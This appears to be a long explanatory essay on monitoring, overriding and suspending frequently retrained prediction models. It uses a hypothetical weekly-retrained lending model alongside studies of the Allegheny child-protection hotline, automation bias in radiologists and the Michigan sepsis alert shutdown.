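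A ratio of 1 does not prove that the predictions were good. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of models for surgical patients, explains that this kind of check compares only averages, so a model can pass it and still give risks that are too extreme or too moderate. If the five bands above produced 36, 48, 60, 72 and 84 defaults, the total would still be 300, but borrowers in the safest band would have defaulted three times as often as predicted. The lender should therefore calculate the ratio for each band too.

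A weekly ratio is also poor at finding small, lasting errors. If defaults run at 315 a week instead of 300, the ratio is 1.05, well within the normal range, and it can stay there for months. A cumulative-sum chart adds these small excesses together:

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + observed − expected − 7.5)

The 7.5 is half the excess the lender wants to detect, and it pulls the sum back towards zero while the model is well calibrated. If the lender sets the alarm at 85 and defaults run at exactly 315 a week, the sum grows by 7.5 a week and passes 85 in the twelfth week. By a standard approximation, a well-calibrated model would set off a false alarm about once in ten years. A check that looked at each week separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take almost a year on average to find the same problem.

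### A detector for calibration drift in hospitals

*Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that tracks the whole calibration curve instead of one ratio. The curve gives the observed risk for each level of predicted risk. Whenever a patient's outcome becomes known, the system adjusts the curve slightly towards the new result, so it never has to refit to the full history. A second part monitors the gap between the curve and perfect calibration, and raises an alert when it grows.

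Adaptive sliding windows can detect growth in a model's errors. *Driftage*, a paper on drift-detection software, describes ADWIN, a well-known algorithm of this type. ADWIN keeps a stretch of recent results, splits it into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it reports drift and discards the older part. The stretch is therefore long while results are stable and short after a change.

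The system that Davis and colleagues built detected calibration drift accurately in simulations and case studies. Each alert comes with a window of recent patients for updating the model, and in the simulations most of these patients came from after the change. This is an advantage over a rule that always refits on a fixed period, such as the latest two years. In an announcement, Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team worked, also based its claim of high accuracy on simulated data. Simulations are well suited to testing a detector because the researchers know when the drift began, but they don't show how many real alerts would justify an update.

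Later systems have linked similar monitors to updates, as Levy and colleagues did for their COVID-19 model. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* proposes a bedside warning system that tracks the average gap between predicted and observed risks over recent patients with known outcomes. If the gap stays above a limit, the system refits only the last step, which converts the underlying models' scores into probabilities.

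*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* supports monitoring calibration. Over five simulated years, a calibration measure drifted more than the AUC, sensitivity or specificity. In the same study, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing.

### Fifty-two versions later

All these methods need outcomes, and the lender waits 12 months for them. Its first weekly version approves loans in week 1, and the last of those loans reaches its first anniversary at the end of week 53. The lender then has a full record for version 1, but by that time the pipeline has released 52 more versions, which have approved about 312,000 loans. The record for version 53, now in service, will not be complete for another year.

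Detecting the fault takes even longer. If the excess of 15 defaults a week began with the first version, the cumulative-sum chart would need results from 12 weeks of lending and would signal the problem at the end of week 64. By then the lender would have made 64 weeks of loans with the same fault, and about 960 more borrowers would default on those loans than it had expected.

Each of the 12 results on the chart also comes from a different version. The chart therefore shows how the pipeline performed about a year ago, and rarely covers the version scoring applicants today. It is still useful, because a fault in the code or the data sources can affect every version. But the lender cannot conclude that version 53 is sound because version 1 was, especially if someone has changed an input since.

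The lender can test the current version by using it to score the year-old applications whose outcomes have just arrived. This would catch a coefficient that the latest re-estimation had spoiled, but not a change in how more recent borrowers repay.

Releasing less often would make the record easier to interpret, though full results would still take a year. With monthly releases, the lender would put out only 12 more versions before the first one's full results arrived, and it could judge each version on about four times as many loans.

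### When a working model looks inaccurate

A model that changes what people do distorts both its training data and its measured accuracy. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a diagnostic model for emergency patients, warns that a model's measured performance can fall because hospitals have adopted it.

In the earlier example of 100 flagged patients, warnings cut the number of deaths from 50 to 40. The observed-to-expected ratio is then 40/50, or 0.8, and monitoring would indicate that the model overestimates risk.

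The hospital could calculate the ratio separately for patients whose doctors received a warning and those whose doctors did not. Ratios of 0.8 in the first group and 1.0 in the second would fit equally well with effective warnings or with a model that exaggerates high risks. To distinguish the two, the hospital could compare current death rates with those from a shadow run, when nobody acted on the predictions. If 50 of every 100 flagged patients died during the shadow run and 40 do now, the improvement probably came from the warnings or from better treatment in general. That baseline grows less useful as care changes, and a hospital that updates its model often would have to repeat the shadow run or keep withholding some predictions.

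Monitoring what staff do after a warning also helps. If the ratio falls to 0.8 while doctors ignore nearly every warning, the warnings are unlikely to have saved anyone, and overprediction is the better explanation.

### Small groups

The lender approves about 240 students a week and expects 12 of them to default. If 18 do, the ratio of actual to expected defaults is 1.5, but chance alone produces ratios that high too often for one week's results to show that the model underpredicts defaults. The lender needs outcomes for about 670 students, or three weeks of lending, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size. For a group with 20 borrowers a week, it needs about 34 weeks of lending. Including the delay before outcomes are known, the lender would take about 20 months to establish that members of this group default 50% more often than predicted.

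The stability index performs worse here. For 20 people in five bands, it averages about 0.2 when nothing has changed, so a pipeline with the usual thresholds would flag the group most weeks. Small portfolios are not rare in banking. Potgieter and colleagues point to South African banks that report some with fewer than 100 borrowers.

The lender can make some comparisons between groups before it knows the outcomes of its loans. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes outcome parity from performance parity. Outcome parity compares decisions, such as the share of each group that the lender approves, so the lender can measure it the same week. Performance parity compares errors, which requires known outcomes. A sudden drop in approvals for one group doesn't prove that the model is wrong, but it is a good reason to read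 some of that group's files.

### Alarm fatigue

Each added check produces more false alarms. If the lender tests 40 inputs a week and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, it gets two false alarms a week on average, or 104 a year. With one real fault a year, fewer than 1% of alerts are genuine. Investigating every alert, at two hours each, would take more than five working weeks a year.

Large samples make this worse. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers were 50% men when it built its model and are now 50.5% men, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly any analyst would want to be alerted to such a small change.

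The cost of an alert depends on what people do with it. If investigating each alert takes two hours and costs the lender $100, and a missed fault costs $200,000, the lender should investigate all 105 alerts, for about $10,500. In practice, people stop opening alerts that are nearly always false, as engineers at Meta did when they silenced theirs. This is normal, and the lender should plan for its analysts to do the same.

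The lender could require an input to fail two weeks running before anyone gets an alert. If the false alarms are independent, this cuts them from 104 a year to about five and delays genuine warnings by a week. That delay matters little when final outcomes take a year, but it is far too long for a broken feed that leaves scores missing. The lender could also set limits by the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. Neither measure helps much with slow drift, which produces the same mildly abnormal result every week until the staff get used to it.

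### What the 2025 review found

Published work on monitoring gives limited guidance on these problems. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 100 academic studies and 36 other sources, such as white papers and tool documentation, up to early 2025. Only about 13% of them evaluated their approach in an industrial setting. Just over half relied on laboratory tests, simulations or similar academic work, and nearly a quarter proposed a solution without evaluating it. Nearly 70% of the sources from outside academic publishing mentioned no limitations.

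The 136 studies in the review focused mostly on model performance and data drift. Only one monitored business results or users' engagement with the system, and only one stated that it aimed to prevent alert fatigue. The review lists a cumulative-sum statistic for just one study.

Nearly half of the approaches need no known outcomes, which could make them useful to a lender. Some track shifts in the data, and others use the model's own confidence or compare its predictions with those of a second model trained for the same task. A lender's second model would have learned from the same year-old loans, so both models could make the same wrong predictions about today's borrowers. One study that does use outcomes reports that it ignored the delay before they arrive. Another notes that predictions influence treatment, which makes performance hard to measure.

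These figures describe published work, and everyday practice in hospitals and banks may be better or worse. The review also left out papers that only present a new way of detecting drift, so it understates the amount of statistical work. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) names the lack of plans for monitoring after release as one of the barriers to putting cancer models into use.

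### When an alarm starts a re-estimation

The simplest way to deal with too many alerts is to have the pipeline respond to them automatically. *Advanced behavioral malware detection* describes a system that detects harmful software and retrains itself when it detects drift. In tests on 50 simulated drifts, it correctly detected 96% and recovered in 4.2 minutes on average. That speed is useful against attackers, but four minutes is too short for anyone to find out why the data changed.

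Automatically re-estimating the model may not fix the lender's error. When the new credit provider's marketing adds an enquiry to everyone's record, the stability index rises and the pipeline re-estimates the model. But the newest loans with known outcomes are a year old and predate the extra enquiries, so the new version learns the old relationship between enquiries and outcomes and again scores applicants too high. If the pipeline keeps the old reference shares, the alarm fires again the next week and the pipeline produces another version with the same fault.

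If the pipeline instead takes the latest applicants as its new reference, the alarm stops. An index of 0.135 one week falls to roughly zero the next, and someone reading the log might reasonably think the re-estimation had solved the problem. Gradual changes may never set off an alarm. If the five bands had moved from equal shares to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% in five equal weekly steps, each week's index against the week before would have been only about 0.005 or 0.006. A pipeline that renews its reference with every version would have raised no alarm. The lender can prevent this by also keeping one fixed reference.

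Davis, Embí and Matheny suggest that a monitoring system could update most models automatically in the background and alert data scientists when an update fails to restore acceptable performance. A hospital with dozens of models and a small team may have no better option. Davis and colleagues also acknowledge that such a system may update a model for differences too small to matter clinically, and that it can't revise or extend a model without users' involvement.

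A standard of acceptable performance can miss faulty records, because an update can restore the measured performance without fixing them. In the example of the collections office that stopped sending its files, the observed-to-expected ratio returns to 1 once the pipeline has lowered its predictions, and the standard then gives no one a reason to investigate. The lender could let the pipeline make the correction but keep the alert open until a named person has recorded what caused the alert.

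## Letting people override a prediction or switch the model off

The lender may wait a year for outcomes before it learns that its model has scored borrowers wrongly, but a loan officer reviewing an application can sometimes see within minutes that a score makes no sense. The officer can decide that case without the score, but the model keeps running and the next officer gets the same kind of score. A risk manager can suspend the model so that it affects no decisions until the lender switches it back on. When analysts refitted the model by hand, an officer with a complaint could phone the person who had built it. Now that a pipeline refits it weekly, officers have nobody to call unless the lender appoints someone.

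### What each person needs

| | Loan officer setting aside one score | Risk manager suspending the model |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The application, the original credit report and the score | Officers' complaints, override counts for each version, a log of recent changes |
| Authority | Permission to decide against the score without a penalty | Written power to stop the model without waiting for a committee |
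| Time | Minutes to read the file | Hours from the first credible report to a decision |
| Fallback | The officer's own judgement, or a colleague's | An earlier version, a simple rule, or enough staff to decide by hand |

An officer may formally have this authority but be unable to use it in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that oversight requires, among other conditions, that overriding not harm a reviewer's career under a productivity target. Suppose the lender expects 30 decisions in an eight-hour day, one every 16 minutes, and asks for a 20-minute written justification of each override. An officer who overrides three scores falls almost four applications behind, while agreeing with a doubtful score takes no extra time.

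Managers often find it hard to know when to suspend a model. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* advises agencies to decide in advance which thresholds or patterns would trigger a suspension. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposal for hospitals, also recommends that each model have a named owner and that hospitals have a record of the version in use that doesn't depend on the vendor. Without such a record, a manager can't tell whether complaints began with a new version.

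The power to suspend a model is limited more by the fallback than by any rule about suspension. The lender receives 2,000 applications per working day. If it has 20 officers who can each decide 30 a day by hand, a suspension leaves 1,400 applicants a day waiting, and a manager will hesitate to suspend the model even with strong evidence of a fault. An earlier version could score those applications, unless the fault is in data that both versions use. The lender could also prepare a simple written rule in advance for the clearest cases, which would be cruder but would not depend on the pipeline.

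### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of possible child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a referral, which means sending an investigator. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the chance of another call about the child. The tool shows the highest score from either model for any child on the referral. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the referral a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

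For a time, some of those scores were wrong because live database queries were incorrectly returning zeros for some counts and yes-or-no facts. The tool could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to find out whether workers followed the wrong scores. They compared the score that workers saw with one recalculated later from the correct inputs. The recalculation is imperfect because some records change as a case develops. For example, a different person may be named as the perpetrator a month later. The researchers think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

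The researchers compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with later decisions up to December 2017. They left out referrals without a score, those that the law required the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals, covering 27,575 records of individual children. The paper does not include a count of the wrong scores. Most of the scores shown were equal or very close to the correct ones, but some placement scores were more than 12 points too low.

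| Referrals while the tool was in use | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown 11–15, correct score the same or lower | Around 30% |

The rates in the last two rows differ, so the workers were not following the tool blindly. When a referral's correct score earned the mandatory label, workers screened it in at about the same rate whatever score they saw. They did not simply ignore the tool either, because the screen-in rate for these referrals rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, while the overall rate stayed near 45%.

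Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. Below the top band, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones, and 57% of the families mistakenly labelled mandatory still got an investigation. By contrast, a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that judges who received sentencing recommendations with clerical errors tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People's corrections may depend on which mistake they fear more, and a hotline worker probably fears missing a child in danger.

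The investigations give some support to the workers' judgement. Among screened-in referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. There is no such check for the families workers screened out.

The correct score in this study is what the model would have predicted from the right inputs, so it could still be wrong about the child. The fault also didn't affect scores at random, because a false zero changes a score only when the true value isn't zero. It would have hidden a family's history where there was one, and a worker reading the file could see that history immediately. The same workers might do much worse with an error that the file wouldn't reveal, such as a coefficient that is slightly too small.

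### The records behind the score

The workers could check the score against what the caller had said and against the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, but they can't answer that from their study.

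The tool showed only the score, without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have led workers to trust the summary and stop opening the original records. The lender's safest design is probably to show the inputs beside a link to their source. In the earlier example of the timed-out credit lookups, an officer viewing the pipeline's data would have seen the same false missed payment that the model received, but could have opened the credit bureau's own report and seen that the borrower had paid.

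Correcting cases one by one did not repair the tool. *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that the county confirmed the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores for more than two years. During the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, workers screened in about 30% of the referrals with the lowest scores. Reading a sample of those files each month might have revealed families whose history the tool had missed. Someone has to be responsible for checking overrides for signs of problems with the model.

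Carnegie Mellon researchers found that workers' discretion also reduced the racial disparity in investigations that the tool would have produced. According to the Associated Press, if the tool had acted alone at a comparable overall rate, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported, compared with about half of all other children.

### When people follow wrong predictions

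Other evidence on human oversight is much less encouraging. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches. Some documents restrict decisions made solely by a machine, and an agency can satisfy them by having someone click "approve". Others rely on officials having the discretion to override the algorithm. A third group calls for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, though officials are usually expected to understand the algorithm and avoid relying on it too much.

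Green argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's advice, the usual remedy, can increase people's trust in advice that is wrong. Green concludes that oversight rules make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame for their errors onto front-line staff. He would instead require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using the algorithm.

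That demand for evidence seems right, but Green's argument about overrides is incomplete. When a judge detains a defendant against the tool's advice, we usually can't see whether release would have gone well. The racial difference at equal scores is strong evidence of inconsistent treatment, but it doesn't show how many individual overrides were mistaken. Green mentions the Allegheny result in half a sentence, alongside a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

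Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount contrary information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest measurements of it, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

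| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, even for the most experienced group. But the researchers invented the suggestions and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the figures don't predict error rates in a clinic. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice also lowered their accuracy well below its level without advice, while correct advice helped them greatly.

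More recently, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reported a far smaller effect. It compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants first made their own identification and then saw AI advice. They abandoned their own answer for wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The design covers only mistakes people make by following advice, not problems they miss because the system doesn't flag them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

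A better model can make this worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was good, a pattern the study called "falling asleep at the wheel".

### What could explain the difference

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on subjects they neither knew nor cared about, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the radiologists were also experts reading the kind of image they read at work.

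The Allegheny workers had separate evidence, from the call and the county's records, that could contradict the score, while the radiologists had the image and a suggestion about it. The military participants had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may be why so few changed it, though their task also differed. Time pressure is another plausible cause, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on it as ambiguous.

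*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a child-protection tool in another US county, under conditions much like Allegheny's. The trial covered 4,681 referrals, each discussed by a team of about five workers. For a random set of families, the team could choose whether to look at a score from 1 to 20, and it remained free to decide whom to investigate. Teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions. Children in the families with available scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation had not changed.

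The teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores, so obeying the tool doesn't explain this result. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could discuss what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the trial had no group of families whose cases were decided by the algorithm alone. The trial gives good evidence for leaving people free to disagree with the tool, but little evidence that they would notice a fault in it, because the trial randomised access to the score and not errors in the score.

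These results suggest that the lender should show the score after the officer has read the application and recorded a provisional decision, and should make disagreeing with the score as quick as agreeing. The officer also needs information that the model lacks. If the lender can't supply any, requiring the officer's approval mostly just delays the decision.

### How a Michigan hospital stopped its sepsis alerts

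Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100, and alerted staff when a score reached 6. In spring 2020, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

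In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI, which one of them chaired, decided to switch the model off. They write that the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising spurious alerts. None of the published accounts mentions a replacement, including the hospital's own article, Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Staff presumably went back to their ordinary checks.

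Wong and colleagues later counted alerts at 24 hospitals, and their figures fit the nurses' complaint. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

These counts don't show that the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have warranted an alert. Wong and colleagues did not test accuracy, but they point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that a response designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19. A committee can therefore have good reason to suspend a model before anyone has measured its accuracy.

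A monitor could have helped the nurses make their case sooner. Two weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, total daily alerts were only about 13% higher than in the week of those cases, which is easy to miss, but alerts per patient had already risen from 9% to 15%. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends setting an alert budget before release, such as a maximum per clinician per shift, and considering withdrawal if alerts keep rising without a matching rise in clinical action.

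### Why an override rate means little by itself

In a response to Allegheny County, Eubanks (2018), a critic of the tool, cited the county's figure that workers dismissed 30% of the referrals with the highest risk classification. The county treated workers' freedom to disagree as a safeguard, while Eubanks read the 30% as an unacceptable error rate in the model. Both could be right, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell.

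A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. At each of two hypothetical lenders, officers override 200 of 10,000 scores a week, or 2%. In this example, a score is wrong if a careful second review of the file would reverse the recommended decision.

| | Good model, attentive officers | Poor model, inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 220 | 1,000 |
| Overrides that correct a wrong score | 180 | 100 |
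| Overrides that reverse a right score | 20 | 100 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 90% | 50% |
| Share of wrong scores caught | 82% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after overrides | 60 | 1,000 |

The officers at the second lender cause as many wrong decisions as they prevent, so their review doesn't reduce the total. A manager who watched only the 2% would see no difference between the two lenders.

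To tell which of the two situations it is in, a lender has to check cases where nobody overrode the score. Experienced reviewers could reassess a random 200 of one week's 9,800 such files without seeing the score or the original decision. They would find about one wrong decision at the first lender and about 18 at the second. At 20 minutes a file, the check takes about 67 hours, so the lender might do it once a quarter.

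A lender can use repayment data to judge an override only if the officer approved the loan. When an officer rejects someone the model would have approved, there is no repayment to track, so the lender needs a second person to review the application.

The accuracy of overrides can also mislead. At Michigan before the pandemic, only 12% of the patients who set off a sepsis alert had sepsis, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the study's 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis. But a doctor who dismissed every alert would also have dismissed the correct warnings for the other 843.

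*Stuck on Suggestions* measures automation bias more directly, by counting the cases where a person first judged correctly and then changed to the system's wrong answer. The lender could hide the score on 100 applications a week until the officer has entered a provisional decision. If 10% of scores are wrong, ten weeks would produce about 100 applications with wrong scores, and the lender could compare the officers' first and final decisions on them.

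Breaking the override rate down by person and by model version also helps explain it. If officers receive applications at random and one overrides 15% while another overrides almost none, the difference comes from the officers. If everyone's rate doubles on the day a new version goes into service, the new version is the more likely cause.

### Timing a suspension and practising it

The time to suspension runs from the start of a fault to when the model stops affecting decisions. Suppose a faulty version wrongly rejects 3% of applicants, or 60 people each working day. Officers take ten days to notice a pattern, managers take three more to decide, and an engineer needs an hour to switch the model off. By then, the model has wrongly rejected about 780 people. A shared log of officers' complaints that halved the ten days would prevent 300 of these rejections, while a faster switch would prevent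 almost none.

A drill tests parts of the switch-off process that accuracy reports don't cover. The lender could tell the manager on duty, without warning, to suspend the model for one branch for a morning. It would time the decision and the switch-off separately, and count the applications that piled up. Cloudflare's practice runs of its emergency access served a similar purpose. The drill would also show whether officers can still decide applications without the model's scores.

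The lender can also test whether officers notice errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases that the system is known to get wrong. The lender could mix 50 such cases into a month's work, holding back the decisions so that no applicant receives a false one. If officers question 35 of the 50, they catch roughly 70% of errors of that kind. The rate would be weak evidence of how often they catch errors unlike those in the planted cases.

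### When overrides become training data

A pipeline stores every override, but using these as corrections when the model is retrained does not always improve the training data. Suppose the two lenders train their next versions to reproduce the officers' final decisions. The first lender's data contain 60 wrong decisions where the model alone would have made 220, so the new version has better examples to learn from. The second lender's data contain 1,000 wrong decisions, as many as its model made alone. Of these, 900 are the model's own errors, which nobody questioned and which now look as if a person had approved them.

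An override also doesn't always mean the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a call worker has to weigh the agency's resources and any recent investigation of the family as well as risk. A worker might accept that a child's risk is high and still see no use in a second visit within a month. If the pipeline records that decision as a low-risk case, the model learns to underestimate the risk to similar children. The override form should therefore have separate boxes for "the score looks wrong" and "the score may be right, but I decided otherwise".

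The problem remains if the lender trains the model on outcomes instead of decisions, because overrides affect which outcomes the lender sees. An example is the borrowers whom officers approved for their steady jobs despite a missed payment. The lender can limit this effect by marking such loans in the training data and recording why the officer approved them.

People's judgement can also enter a model through its inputs. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the Epic model was no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model may have been picking up doctors' suspicions from what they ordered. A doctor who orders a blood test and then sees a high score might take the score as independent confirmation, even though it partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

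One way to use human decisions more carefully is to learn only from those on which experts agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explores this with data from the Allegheny hotline. Agreement filters out one person's quirks but not a prejudice they all share. Workers who have all seen the same score may also agree because of it, so the provisional decisions that officers recorded before the score appeared are a better source.

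## Who can still understand and correct a model that changes every week

An override corrects one decision, but someone still has to find out why the score was wrong, and a weekly pipeline may replace that version of the model before anyone does. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the general problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine may have finished its task by then, and their criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

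Wiener's main example was a program that learned draughts from the record of past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought that such automatic methods keep a machine's designer and operator from really understanding many of its steps. Even if they can switch the machine off, they need to know when to do it. He compared them to a patient whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no information about the position of his legs. He also imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

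The lender is in much the same position as the factory owner. It can stop its pipeline within an hour, but it waits a year to learn who defaults. Its problem is milder than Wiener's in one respect, because each version of the model is a formula that an analyst could understand in a few days, although a new version replaces it the following week.

### From 40 hours of review a year to 7,300

Assume that a thorough review of one version takes 20 hours, which is half the five working days assumed earlier.

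| Release schedule | Versions a year | Review hours a year | Applications each version scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 2 | 40 | 260,000 |
| Weekly | 52 | 1,040 | 10,000 |
| Daily | 365 | 7,300 | About 1,400 |

At about 2,000 working hours a year, reviewing weekly releases takes half of one analyst's time, and reviewing daily releases takes more than three and a half analysts. Money is probably not the obstacle to weekly reviews. At $50 an hour they cost $52,000 a year, so if a bad version costs the lender $200,000, the reviews pay for themselves by stopping one bad version about every four years.

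Delay is harder to fix by hiring, because extra reviewers can study more versions at once but can't make any one version much easier to understand. Twenty hours of review takes two and a half working days. If a daily version goes live while an analyst is still reviewing it, two newer ones will have gone live by the time she finishes. If the lender holds the version until she is done, it gives up most of the speed for which it chose daily releases. Reviewers would probably also read the fortieth weekly version less carefully than the first, since each version shares most of its training data with the last.

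### What each group used to know

Analysts who refit a model by hand learn about that version by doing the work. When a pipeline refits the model instead, they know how the pipeline makes new versions but may know nothing about the one in service.

| Group | With two hand-built versions a year | With a new version every week |
|---|---|---|
| Model builders | Could explain the current coefficients | Know the training code and its settings |
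| Independent validators, who check models they did not build | Examined each version before its release | Examine the pipeline, then read its reports |
| Platform engineers, who run the software | Installed what the analysts gave them | Control what reaches applicants |
| Loan officers | Had six months to learn one model's habits | Have a week |
| Outside auditors | Tested the model in use | Test a version that is gone before they report |
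| Applicants | Could ask about the model that refused them | May have to ask about a version no longer in service |

The builders lose the least, because they can inspect any stored version. Platform engineers gain influence, often without knowing much about credit. They can see that a release finished without errors, but may have no reason to wonder why a missed payment suddenly counts for less. Loan officers know that a missed payment should count, but they can't see its coefficient.

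A lender can design its pipeline to keep validators independent. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* divides the work among four roles with separate storage permissions. A proposer suggests changes, an operator runs the jobs, an independent evaluator keeps the test data, and a release owner decides. The release owner is not allowed to be the only reviewer of their own research. The developers had not yet run this process. The lender would most need a set of test loans that the builders and their programs cannot open.

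An outside auditor's findings may be out of date by the time the auditor reports them. Suppose an auditor receives the current version of a lender's model on 1 March and reports on 1 May that it rejects too many students. By then the pipeline has released eight or nine newer versions, and the lender can truthfully reply that the audited version is no longer in use. The auditor could avoid this by handing over the test with the report, so that the pipeline runs it on every later version and sends back the results. That would make the audit more useful than a yearly audit of a hand-built model, provided the lender can't change the test without the auditor knowing.

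### An applicant who complains three months later

Applicants lose the most, since their only access to the model was always through the lender's staff. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 9.5%. In March it refuses a woman whose predicted risk is 5% without her missed payment and 9.6% with it. The missed payment has a coefficient of 0.7 in that version. When she complains in June, 13 versions later, the coefficient is 0.6. The current version puts her risk at 8.8%, which is low enough for approval.

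An officer who rescores a March refusal in June can offer the applicant a loan, but still can't say whether the refusal was justified. The coefficient may have changed because of ordinary changes in the data, or the refusal may have rested on a failed credit lookup that the software recorded as a missed payment. In the second case, a fresh credit report gives her a risk of 5%, she gets her loan, and nobody looks for the other applicants with the same false entry.

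To reproduce the March score, the lender needs:

- the identifier of the version and a digest of the model file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does
- the inputs exactly as the model received them, and the application and credit report behind them
- the code that prepared those inputs, including any edits that the engineers had not yet saved to the shared code store
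- the versions of the supporting software
- the score, the cut-off in force that day, and the officer's decision with its reason

These records show what the model did. To find out why that version gave a missed payment so much weight, an analyst also needs its training data, its settings and the seed that fixed any random choices in fitting. Storage is rarely an obstacle. At 100 kilobytes an application, a year of decision records fills about 52 gigabytes, although snapshots of the training data take more. Privacy is a more serious problem, since the lender has to keep the financial records of people it turned away.

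Records can be wrong even when everyone means to keep them properly. In the security tool's tests, the developers recorded the model files only at the start, and Ollama, the program that served the models, automatically converted two of them when it first loaded them. Ollama used the old files for the first requests and the new files for the rest, but the report still listed the old digests. One of the new files was identical to the reference model, so from then on the developers were comparing that model with a copy of itself.

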